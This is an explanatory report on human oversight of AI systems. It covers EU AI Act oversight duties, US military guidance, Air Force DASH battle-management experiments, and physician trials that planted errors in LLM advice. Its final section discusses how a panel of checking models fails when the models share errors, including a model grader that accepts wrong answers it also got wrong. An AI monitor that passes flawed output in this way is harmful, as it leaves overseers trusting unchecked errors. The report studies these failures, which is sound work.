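| Articles 14 and 26, uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

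Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agency that starts using an AI claims assessor in mid-2027 could have three years before Article 14 applies to it.

The Commission can also limit parts of the Act, including the design duty in Article 14, for products where EU product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. This power doesn't extend to the deployer's duties in Article 26.

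The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*). According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

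The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, released it for comment in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German comment period ended on 7 October. Its table of contents distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, and includes clauses on overloaded overseers and on how quickly people have to react. The two clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it together take up less than a page, so they are unlikely to prescribe a test in much detail.

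Such a clause also affects people outside companies and trade bodies, and outsiders have had trouble following the work on standards. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the process more open.

The Commission's classification guidelines are also a draft, with the final version due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Separate guidelines will cover how to comply with Articles 14 and 26, but the amended Act sets no deadline for them. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14.

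### What would count as compliance

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not set the share of errors that overseers must catch. Suppose a model assesses 10,000 benefit claims a year and gets 500 wrong. Officials correct 300 of these but also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 sound recommendations, which adds 190 errors. Oversight has reduced wrong decisions from 500 to 390, but the article does not settle whether that is effective.

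On a lenient reading, the provider complies if it supplies clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working override button. The wording partly supports this, because it requires that people be "enabled" to oversee the system, not that they succeed. On a stricter reading, people can oversee a system effectively only if trained users have been shown to catch serious errors under realistic conditions. This reading better fits the article's purpose, since an override button doesn't protect anyone if officials cannot tell when to press it. A regulator or court could adopt either reading.

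A single error rate for all systems would make little sense, because a wrongly refused benefit does more harm than a payment that arrives a day late. Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk. Providers could still set a target for each use, test users with seeded errors before selling the system, and report how many errors the users caught and how many sound recommendations they rejected. A deployer could repeat the test with its own staff and workload. The results would be much stronger evidence than training certificates, although Article 14 does not expressly require such tests.

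### Examining competence with the AI switched on

Article 26 requires competence but does not explain how to establish it, and most existing measures of AI literacy are a poor guide. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance. The others mostly ask people to rate their own skill. Knowledge tests are somewhat better, but a person who knows that models invent facts may still miss an invented fact under time pressure.

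Peh and colleagues propose a work-sample test, in which candidates do a piece of the job with a live AI. The obvious problem is that the AI may do the task by itself, so that someone who copies its answer scores as well as a skilled user. They call the success rate of the cheapest strategy, usually sending the AI's own output, the question's AI floor. If *c* is this floor and *F* is the probability that a candidate can do the human part of the task, the probability of passing is:

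P = c + (1 − c) × F

Suppose a candidate can do the human part of a question half the time. If the AI alone passes the question with probability 0.6 (the floor, c), the candidate passes with probability P = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, mostly because of the AI. The floor also multiplies the information the question gives about the person by 1 − c/P, which is 0.25 here. An examiner therefore needs four such questions to learn as much as from one that the AI never passes alone. With a floor of 0.1, the factor is 0.82, so little information is lost.

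Before using a question, examiners therefore have to measure its floor by running the same fixed version of the model on it many times. If the model fails 59 runs out of 59, they can be 95% confident that the floor is below 5%. They should try the best low-effort strategy, such as asking the AI to check its own answer, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes, which could be expensive if updates are frequent.

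Examiners mark the finished work regardless of who wrote which sentence, then test the candidate's understanding with the AI switched off. For checking tasks, they measure how well candidates tell sound text from faulty text separately from how readily they object in general, so candidates gain nothing by rejecting everything. A serious failure caps the mark, however good the rest is. Medical exams offer a precedent, where many students at one school earned high overall marks while missing steps essential to patient safety.

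A benefits agency could adapt this by giving officials closed claims, the original documents and the model they use at work. The model would miss a decisive letter in some claims and make a sound recommendation in others. Officials who wrongly refused a claimant in urgent need could not score above a set limit. The agency would need many claims, because performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another.

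The evidence so far is mainly about whether people can pass by copying. In about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found that a current model could still do tasks made harder in many familiar ways. In their grading tests, one plain copier in 155 passed. These results suggest the design can keep out people who only copy, but they do not show that people who pass make better decisions at work. The researchers keep the real questions and scoring constants secret for security, which makes the test harder for outsiders to assess.

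Even a valid test would cover only part of Article 26. An official who passes easily may still miss errors when the job allows three minutes per claim, or may stop overriding the model after a manager complains about delays.

### Green's objection that oversight can legitimise flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Green thinks the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. He argues that requiring oversight then makes things worse, because it reassures the public and lets governments adopt faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. It also lets the vendor and the agency blame the official who signed off on the decision when something goes wrong.

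For example, if a model that assesses benefit claims wrongly refuses people with irregular incomes, an agency might add a human reviewer and leave the model unchanged. The reviewer corrects a few refusals and upholds the rest, and the agency can then describe every refusal as a human decision.

Besides human oversight, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and achieve appropriate accuracy. Article 14 gives particular weight to the risks that remain despite these measures. These requirements partly answer the objection, because a provider cannot lawfully leave a badly flawed model as it is and just add a reviewer. But the remaining risks are likely to include the errors that are hardest to spot, which the reviewer is then expected to catch.

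Another reply is that the Act anticipates weak oversight, since it mentions automation bias and requires overseers to have authority and support as well as training. Few teaching guidelines or company policies go as far. Still, being aware of automation bias would not show people how a model reached its result, which is not always clear. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* gave that lack of clarity as one reason people do not always judge AI decisions well.

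Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are often unreliable but concludes that institutions should be designed to compensate for this, much as democracies put checks on officials they do not fully trust. The periodic audits that Yurrita and colleagues recommend are one such check. Imperfect oversight can also be worth having. In the example above, officials prevented a net 110 wrong decisions, and a claimant would probably rather have that protection than none.

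This last point does not refute Green, because he does not argue for removing people from decisions. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. The disagreement is over who has to prove what, and when. The Act's closest requirement is Article 27, under which public bodies must assess the effects of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures, but it requires neither evidence that they work nor public approval.

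## US military guidance and the Air Force's DASH experiments

Before public bodies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show that people can oversee it. The US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War, can gather such evidence more easily than most because it can watch how trained personnel use a tool's advice in a simulated battle. The Air Force has done roughly this since 2025 in two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The published results mostly cover the speed and quality of the tools' suggestions. They include very little about whether people noticed the bad ones, although military guidance on generative AI makes users responsible for doing so.

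### What the guidance asks of users and project leaders

In July 2024 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a memorandum, *Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. *EDD Alignment with DoD AI Guidelines & Guardrails* (Morgan, 2026) goes through the memo section by section and describes the guidelines as best practices and the guardrails as requirements. Morgan, a Marine staff sergeant, wrote it to show that a particular training programme complies with the memo, so it is a helpful guide to the memo's contents but not an impartial one.

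Under the memo, people should check that generative AI is suitable, feasible and advisable for a task before using it. The memo warns about over-dependence and loss of skill, and it prohibits entering classified or personal information into unauthorised tools. Its last section, on human-machine teaming and trust, says personnel "should consider requiring" training for future users on the general risks of generative AI, its proper use, and what the specific tool can and cannot do. A unit that considers this training and decides against it still complies with the clause. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is stricter because it requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary training.

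Morgan's programme shows what fuller training could involve. Students correct AI output before signing it. Junior staff have to explain why an answer is right or wrong, and they sometimes do the task without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. The five main courses take 12.5 hours. Morgan writes that most units have no formal training in generative AI, but gives no source.

*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states the duties of individual users more bluntly. Users are responsible for output once they accept it, and for any product or decision they make with its help. They "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", though the guidance sets aside no time for verification, and they must label documents that contain AI-generated material. Developers must ensure that users can tell which systems rely on generative AI and can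 reject what it produces. The guidance also discourages commands from banning the technology.

Project leaders have a separate toolkit, which CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced in December 2024 to put the memo into practice. It has assessment questions for each stage of a product's life, and adds 33 tools for the risks of generative AI to an earlier toolkit for AI in general. One addition is a prescreening guide for deciding whether generative AI is the right technology. Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, later presented a shorter version for rapid deployment, with only the most essential questions.

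The department's principle of "warfighter trust" is a good standard for judging DASH. CSIAC's *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024), a webinar for defence staff, lists it among six tenets and explains it as justified confidence that comes from training and testing. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* promised a guidebook on red-teaming human-machine teams, or deliberately trying to make them fail. Experimenters could have used such a guidebook to learn how to test whether crews catch bad advice.

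### What applies in late 2026

Far more people now need this guidance. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. It had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by the following June, according to remarks by the Pentagon's chief technology officer (DefenseScoop, 2026). In the letter introducing the platform, Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to use AI every day and wrote that "it should be your teammate" (quoted in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

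GenAI.mil includes reminders to double-check everything it provides, according to Joint Base San Antonio, but some users wanted more help. A reservist told DefenseScoop he was surprised by how little information he had received from leadership, and people who had already used language models for military work said the Pentagon should train users as it does for most of its equipment.

Public documents do not clearly show exactly which rules bind a user in late 2026. Morgan still treated the July 2024 memo as current in January 2026, and CDAO still offered both toolkits on its *Responsible AI* page in December 2025. By then the department had moved CDAO under its research and engineering branch, a change that CDAO (2025) said would speed up adoption. The Marine Corps guidance applies until the Corps replaces it, rescinds it, or makes it part of formal policy.

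Newer rules cover particular jobs. A July 2025 Department of Defense instruction on public affairs has sections on the limits of AI and on oversight of generative AI. In July 2026 the National Guard Bureau added a memo for its public affairs staff, according to NGAUS's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs*. A user's exact duties therefore depend on their service and job.

### How a DASH sprint works

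Air Force battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The Air Force has divided command and control, including their work, into 52 decisions, and each DASH event focuses on one. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts the events at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can easily take part.

According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, developers watch crews work without AI and build tools around what they see, and then crews with the tools compete against crews without them. Executive Gov describes a slightly different design, in which battle managers work through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. The difference matters because crews in the second design have already had practice by the time they use the AI.

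DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes the second event, DASH 2, part of which its reporter watched in July 2025. Six companies and a team of Air Force engineers each built a tool that ranked the available forces for an assigned task. They tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the battle managers, and revised it based on what they heard. Some developers went through the simulation themselves, with instruction from airmen.

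DASH 3 followed in September 2025 with a harder task, which was to generate complete courses of action with several steps and supporting forces. Seven teams again built tools. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and included junior and senior people, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the decisions from the first three sprints in a larger event called MASH, in which one tool recommended possible actions, a second matched forces to them and a third built courses of action. Space Force members took part alongside airmen. Another DASH took place in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions and generated courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*.

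| Event | People without the tools | Tools, or people with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | About 16 minutes; three courses of action | About 8 seconds; ten courses of action, some not viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Up to 90% faster; 97% viable for the best tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings, by one officer's estimate |
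| DASH, July 2026 | No figures published | No figures published |

Most of these numbers come from officers involved in the series, through interviews or press releases. The accounts don't give the number of operators, the number of options that judges scored, or the rules for calling an option viable.

### What the speed figures measure

Sources give different speed figures for DASH 2. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that leads the series, told The War Zone that the algorithm took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make the algorithm about 120 times faster. Col. John Ohlund, who directs that team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. A battle manager who took part said the work took about 10 minutes without AI.

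The number of options is just as unclear. Going from three courses of action to ten is roughly a threefold increase, but Ohlund reported a thirtyfold one. He also said that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Perhaps one figure counts everything the software generated and another counts only a shortlist.

More seriously, the eight seconds covers only the software. Claude said that people would still have to check whether the options were viable. If an operator needed a minute to check each of ten options, a decision would take about ten minutes, and most of the advantage over 16 minutes would disappear. An operator who accepted the first option on the list would be far quicker but would provide little oversight.

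The only figure that clearly covers the people as well as the software comes from MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but with the tool completed five or six in that time, or one about every 8 to 12 minutes. That would be a large gain, although much smaller than the 120-fold one. But it is one officer's estimate, his team had also had a week of practice, and he did not say how many of the extra taskings they got right.

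Full results might settle some of this. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Ohlund said the MASH analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" showed much faster decisions.

### Comparing the best tool with ordinary crews

The DASH 3 quality figures are the most impressive of the series, and they come from an Air Force public affairs office. Its article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), quotes Ohlund as saying that the best tools reached "97% viability and tactical validity". Of the options people produced, 48% were viable.

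This compares the best tool with typical human performance. Picking the tool with the highest score tends to overstate how good it is, because luck usually contributes to the top score. If seven tools each produced a viable option 80% of the time, and judges scored 30 options from each, the highest score would be about 90% on average. Such luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 48% and 97%, unless the judges scored very few options. But it would be fairer to compare the average for all seven tools with typical human performance, or the best tool with the best crew.

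Although the operators were trained, only 48% of what they proposed was viable. One possible reason is that the scenarios included forces that Air Force crews don't normally use. After DASH 2, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. If that was common in DASH 3 too, the comparison partly measured a training gap that the Air Force could also close by teaching people.

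How strong a result 97% is depends on what the judges meant by viable. Ohlund said the tools took account of risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the mix of forces. If an option counted as viable when it met constraints like these, software that checks them before proposing anything would have a built-in advantage. The result would be much stronger if experienced officers judged whether each option would achieve what the commander wanted, without knowing who or what had produced it.

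The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people added it by hand, telling the crews that an airfield had closed or that there was a delay, a method called white carding. Weather was Claude's example of what had gone wrong in DASH 2, when a tool proposed an option unsuited to cloudy conditions. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence about a type of error that the organisers already knew about. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who then commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media that it was important to make weather part of DASH 3, while Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary focus.

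Ohlund said the software in DASH 2 made errors about as often as people did, which he found notable for code written in two weeks. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were viable and valid, and he said a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. He may well be right, but DASH 2 did not test the corrected tool.

These percentages all describe people alone or tools alone. Because the experiments are about human-machine teaming, the most relevant figure would be the percentage of viable options among those that crews submitted after working with a tool. If 97% of a tool's options were viable and a crew using it raised that to 99%, the result would be complementarity. If the crew's figure were 90%, it would have done better to submit the tool's options unchanged. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in MASH, reported "a remarkable increase in the volume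 and quality" of courses of action submitted in the second week. She gave no numbers, and both the tools and the operators had had a week to improve by then.

### Whether anyone measured how often operators caught bad options

None of the accounts gives the share of bad options that operators rejected, or the share of good ones that they wrongly rejected. The Air Force may have recorded these figures without publishing them. But the accounts don't mention deliberately planted errors, and without those, it is hard to measure how well operators catch bad options when a tool produces few of them. If 97% of options are viable, an experimenter would have to show operators more than 1,300, on average, to include 40 bad ones.

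There is some evidence that people noticed problems. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager in DASH 2, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. In DASH 3 the organisers monitored the output, and Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output. His statement is hard to reconcile with the viability figures unless the team meant something narrower, such as invented facts, because even the best tools produced some options that were not viable. It also does not show that the operators would have caught a hallucination.

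MASH came closest to a test of human judgement. The organisers asked the operators to act as expert evaluators and look for weaknesses in the tools' reasoning, with the developers sitting directly behind them. Operators can probably find many faults under these conditions, but a battle manager who has to make the next decision in a few minutes may well find fewer.

Some bad advice would be especially hard to catch. Mucheberger valued the tools because they could suggest space or naval options that he would not have thought of, but those are also the options he is least able to judge. Bainbridge made the same objection to asking an operator to monitor a machine that knows more. Combining tools also adds more chances for error. If each of the three tools in MASH were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. An operator who sees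 a sensible final plan may not notice that the first tool misread the situation.

Ranked lists can also lead to omission errors, because operators may never see a good option that the software ranked low or failed to generate. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the Air Force is learning to distinguish a human in the loop, who helps to create the decision, from a human on the loop, who makes the final choice after the computer has produced, prioritised and sequenced the recommendations. Finney said a person will always make the final decision. However, the risk of omission errors could grow with a human on the loop, because that person knows less about what the computer has set aside.

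### Which tools used language models

The public accounts do not identify any DASH or MASH tool as a language model. They mostly refer to AI "microservices", small programs that each do one job. Henley's article on DASH 3 mentions language models only when discussing hallucinations, which it describes as a risk particularly with such models. Ohlund says the Air Force remains alert to the problem, especially with models that may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms. This suggests that at least some teams used language models or considered using them.

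Other details suggest more conventional software. A program that produces 300 ranked solutions and could be greatly improved by changing one algorithm sounds more like a search through possible combinations than a chatbot. This is only an inference, and a tool could easily use both, with a language model reading incoming messages and a search program working out the options.

Because of this distinction, even a perfect DASH score would show little about how well an officer using GenAI.mil checks a chatbot's draft. A search program can reject any option that breaks a rule its developers have written, so its errors tend to come from missing rules or data, like the missing weather. A language model can also invent a fact or leave one out of a summary, and may do so in fluent prose.

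### Trust and workload as measures of success

Henley's article on DASH 3 presents growing trust as one of the experiment's achievements. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator, was sceptical at first but came to see the AI as a good starting point. She said some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions", and that this increased her trust.

The Air Force has good reason to care about trust, because people don't use tools they distrust. The War Zone describes an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him. If the assistant was sound, switching it off was under-reliance. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) also says that the service's plans depend on whether its people accept such systems.

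But higher trust does not show that operators relied on the AI appropriately. Nguyen's description sounds like healthy reliance, since she treated the output as something to build on. To confirm this, the organisers would have to check whether operators found and fixed the weak parts of the 80% solutions. The department's tenet of justified confidence also requires this check.

Some tools in DASH 2 gave reasons for their rankings. DefenseScoop reported that this gave battle managers more confidence, but none of the accounts shows whether the reasons also helped them reject bad options.

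Workload is a newer measure in the series. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reported in September that researchers had collected workload data at the July event, but gave no numbers. Edwards wrote that Frost used the data to support the claim that airmen and Space Force members face similar mental demands. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reported that Frost also said a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". Publishing the workload scores with and without the tools would let outsiders check whether the tools do free up those resources.

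A lighter workload could help people check advice by freeing up their attention, but it could also mean that they had stopped checking. Researchers cannot tell which is happening from workload scores alone, so they would also need to report how many errors the same operators caught.

### Why the Air Force tests this way

The Air Force's main argument for short, repeated experiments is that they produce better software. Mohan said the vendors had learned through the collaboration to "speak the language" of battle managers, so that their tools fitted naturally into the crews' work. Developers who build a system for years before showing it to a user may find out that it doesn't suit users' work only when it has become expensive to change.

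The sprints also help the Air Force decide what to buy. Finney told DefenseScoop that he wanted to reverse the usual relationship, in which vendors guess what the service needs. The squadron can turn what it learns into written requirements for each decision. For MASH, the Air Force Research Laboratory built software that lets tools from different companies exchange data, so the service can replace a weak tool without replacing the whole system. Officials also say future commanders will have to decide faster than their adversaries, which makes slow procurement a risk.

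These are good reasons to develop tools in this way. The experiments also have advantages as evidence over most laboratory studies of reliance, because the users are trained operators with a realistic workload.

The Air Force runs into difficulty when it uses the same event to build a tool and to prove that it works. Developers adjust the tool to the scenario with the operators' help, and the people who run the programme announce the results. Claude conceded that two weeks was too short to build "the checks and balances" into the software, and the same is probably true of the evaluation.

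The organisers already have most of what a stricter test would need: baseline runs, software that records each run and, at MASH, a single interface for every company's tool. After a sprint, they could stop changing the tools and bring in crews who had not helped to build them. Half the crews would start with the tools and half without, to balance out the effects of practice. Some recommendations would contain planted faults, including options that ignore the weather. Judges would score the final plans without knowing which plans were made with AI.

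Doing all this at every sprint would be expensive and slow the cycle that the Air Force values. It would make more sense to require it before a tool moves from the unclassified laboratory to the classified networks, where crews would use it in a real operation.

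## Two trials in Pakistan: training physicians and warning them of errors

Two randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan relied mainly on planting errors in a tool's advice, a method that does not appear in any of the accounts of DASH. In the first, physicians who had taken a course on AI scored lower when some of a model's recommendations contained errors. In the second, a display that rated each recommendation raised physicians' scores. The published summaries of both trials leave out how often physicians rejected correct advice. Such rejections could matter as much as accepting errors, because in an American trial from 2023 physicians scored well below the model they could consult.

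### How the first trial planted its errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025 and was later published in the journal NEJM AI. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their normal reference sources and could choose whether to read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each case.

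The researchers gave 22 physicians the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they put errors into three of the six recommendations. The Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the trial describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Their difficulty matters because an obvious error mainly tests whether physicians read the advice at all, and an error that no doctor could spot reveals little about their vigilance. Asking a separate group of physicians to look for the errors would have shown how many a careful reader could find.

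Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. The university's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan the team registered in advance, sets out the scoring rubric. For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The findings could earn up to 12 points and the final diagnosis only two, so the score mostly reflects the reasoning a physician wrote down. The researchers therefore also reported how often the top diagnosis was right.

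| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Both differences are too large to attribute to chance, even though the team recruited slightly fewer than the planned 50 physicians.

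### What the 14-point gap measures

Because the researchers assigned physicians to the groups at random, the planted errors almost certainly caused the lower scores. The averages appear to cover all six cases, including three for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap comes from the other three cases, where it is about twice as wide as the overall gap. Physicians given flawed advice would then have found the right top diagnosis in about 62% of these cases, compared with about 90% for the other group. The gap was probably even wider among physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

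The gap between the groups combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. The comparison group had correct advice, which helps physicians who would otherwise have been wrong. The trial cannot separate the two effects because it had no group without the model. Suppose physicians working alone would get 62% of these cases right, and correct advice would raise this to 90%. A group that ignored every flawed recommendation would then score 62%, 28 points below the other group, without having followed any wrong advice.

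For the same reason, the trial does not show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done unaided. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include physicians without a model. They averaged 42.6%, and those with a model averaged 71.4%. Comparing the 42.6% with the later trial's 73.3% does not establish that advice with errors in half the cases is far better than none, because the participants were different and the later cases may have been easier.

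*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that wrong advice misleads physicians. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician had been right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. Physicians do over-rely on models, then, but in this study the model helped them correct more errors than it caused.

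Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) obtained a baseline in another way in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant made suggestions in all of them, but the doctors saw these in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses agreed with its suggestion if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference may reflect over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant.

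### How often a planted error should appear

Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, far more than a physician would tolerate in a product. This high error rate makes a small trial possible, since 22 physicians who each see three errors give 66 chances to observe a failure.

A trial with many errors may also underestimate how often people miss a rare one, because a physician who notices one bad recommendation will probably read the next more carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that addressed this by first building trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced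 radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These drops are also measured against cases with correct suggestions, so they are ambiguous in the same way as the gap in Pakistan. But radiologists working alone would very likely rate more than one in five of those mammograms correctly. Experience seems to have protected people somewhat. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, likewise found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice.

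### A traffic light for doubtful advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports the second trial, which tested a nudge as a remedy for automation bias. A nudge is a change to the display that steers people without taking away any choice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the recommendations for both groups contained errors in three of the six vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw the nudge.

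The nudge had two parts. The first was a line giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that the model is sometimes wrong. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry for the second trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each output a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average set the traffic light's colour.

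| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the nudge probably helped, but the true gain could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The two trials don't establish that the nudge recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first, because the second used a newer model and different participants. The second trial also had no group with error-free advice, so it couldn't show how much the errors had lowered scores.

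The thresholds are also somewhat odd because they compare two different quantities. ChatGPT's accuracy is the share of test questions it gets right, while a model's confidence is a number it gives when prompted, and the two match only if the model is well calibrated. A model that gives 85% to nearly everything would move sound recommendations towards red. Green requires all three models to give exactly 100%, so physicians would presumably see orange on a lot of good advice.

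### Which part of the nudge worked

Both parts appeared together, so the trial cannot show which one raised the scores. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more or less sceptical in general, but only the traffic light could help them identify the three recommendations to doubt. If the accuracy figure caused most of the improvement, an organisation could get the benefit by printing one sentence above the advice, but it should then expect physicians to doubt good advice more as well. Testing this would take two more groups, each shown only one part.

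The average over six cases also doesn't show how physicians responded to correct advice. A 7.6-point gain could mean that they did 15.2 points better on the three flawed cases and no differently on the other three. It could also mean that they did 20 points better on the flawed cases and 4.8 points worse on the sound ones, because they had started to reject good recommendations. Both outcomes give the same average when half the advice is wrong, but the second would give a smaller gain if errors were rarer.

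| Share of advice that is wrong | Gain if only the flawed cases change (+15.2, 0) | Gain if sound cases get worse (+20, −4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 20% | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 0.8 points | −3.6 points |

With a model that is wrong in one case in 20, the second kind of nudge would make physicians worse on average. It might still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were much more dangerous than those it caused, but an organisation would need to know it was making this trade. The registry entry lists comparing the nudge's effect across the colours as a secondary aim, and Qazi and colleagues have promised to release the data when a journal publishes the paper, so an answer may come fairly soon.

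If three models can identify a recommendation as doubtful, the software could withhold it or request a new one, so that the physician doesn't have to find the fault. Showing the doubtful advice with a red light makes most sense when the physician has information that the models lack, such as how the patient looked. In a trial with written vignettes, physicians and models have nearly the same information.

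### When all the models make the same mistake

A panel of models helps only if some of them detect the adviser's error. Suppose two checking models each miss 10% of an adviser's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of the errors, but if they always miss the same ones, both will miss 10% and the second model adds nothing.

Real models are somewhere in between, and there are signs that they are close to the bad end. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also used one model to mark the answers of others, and it marked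 wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

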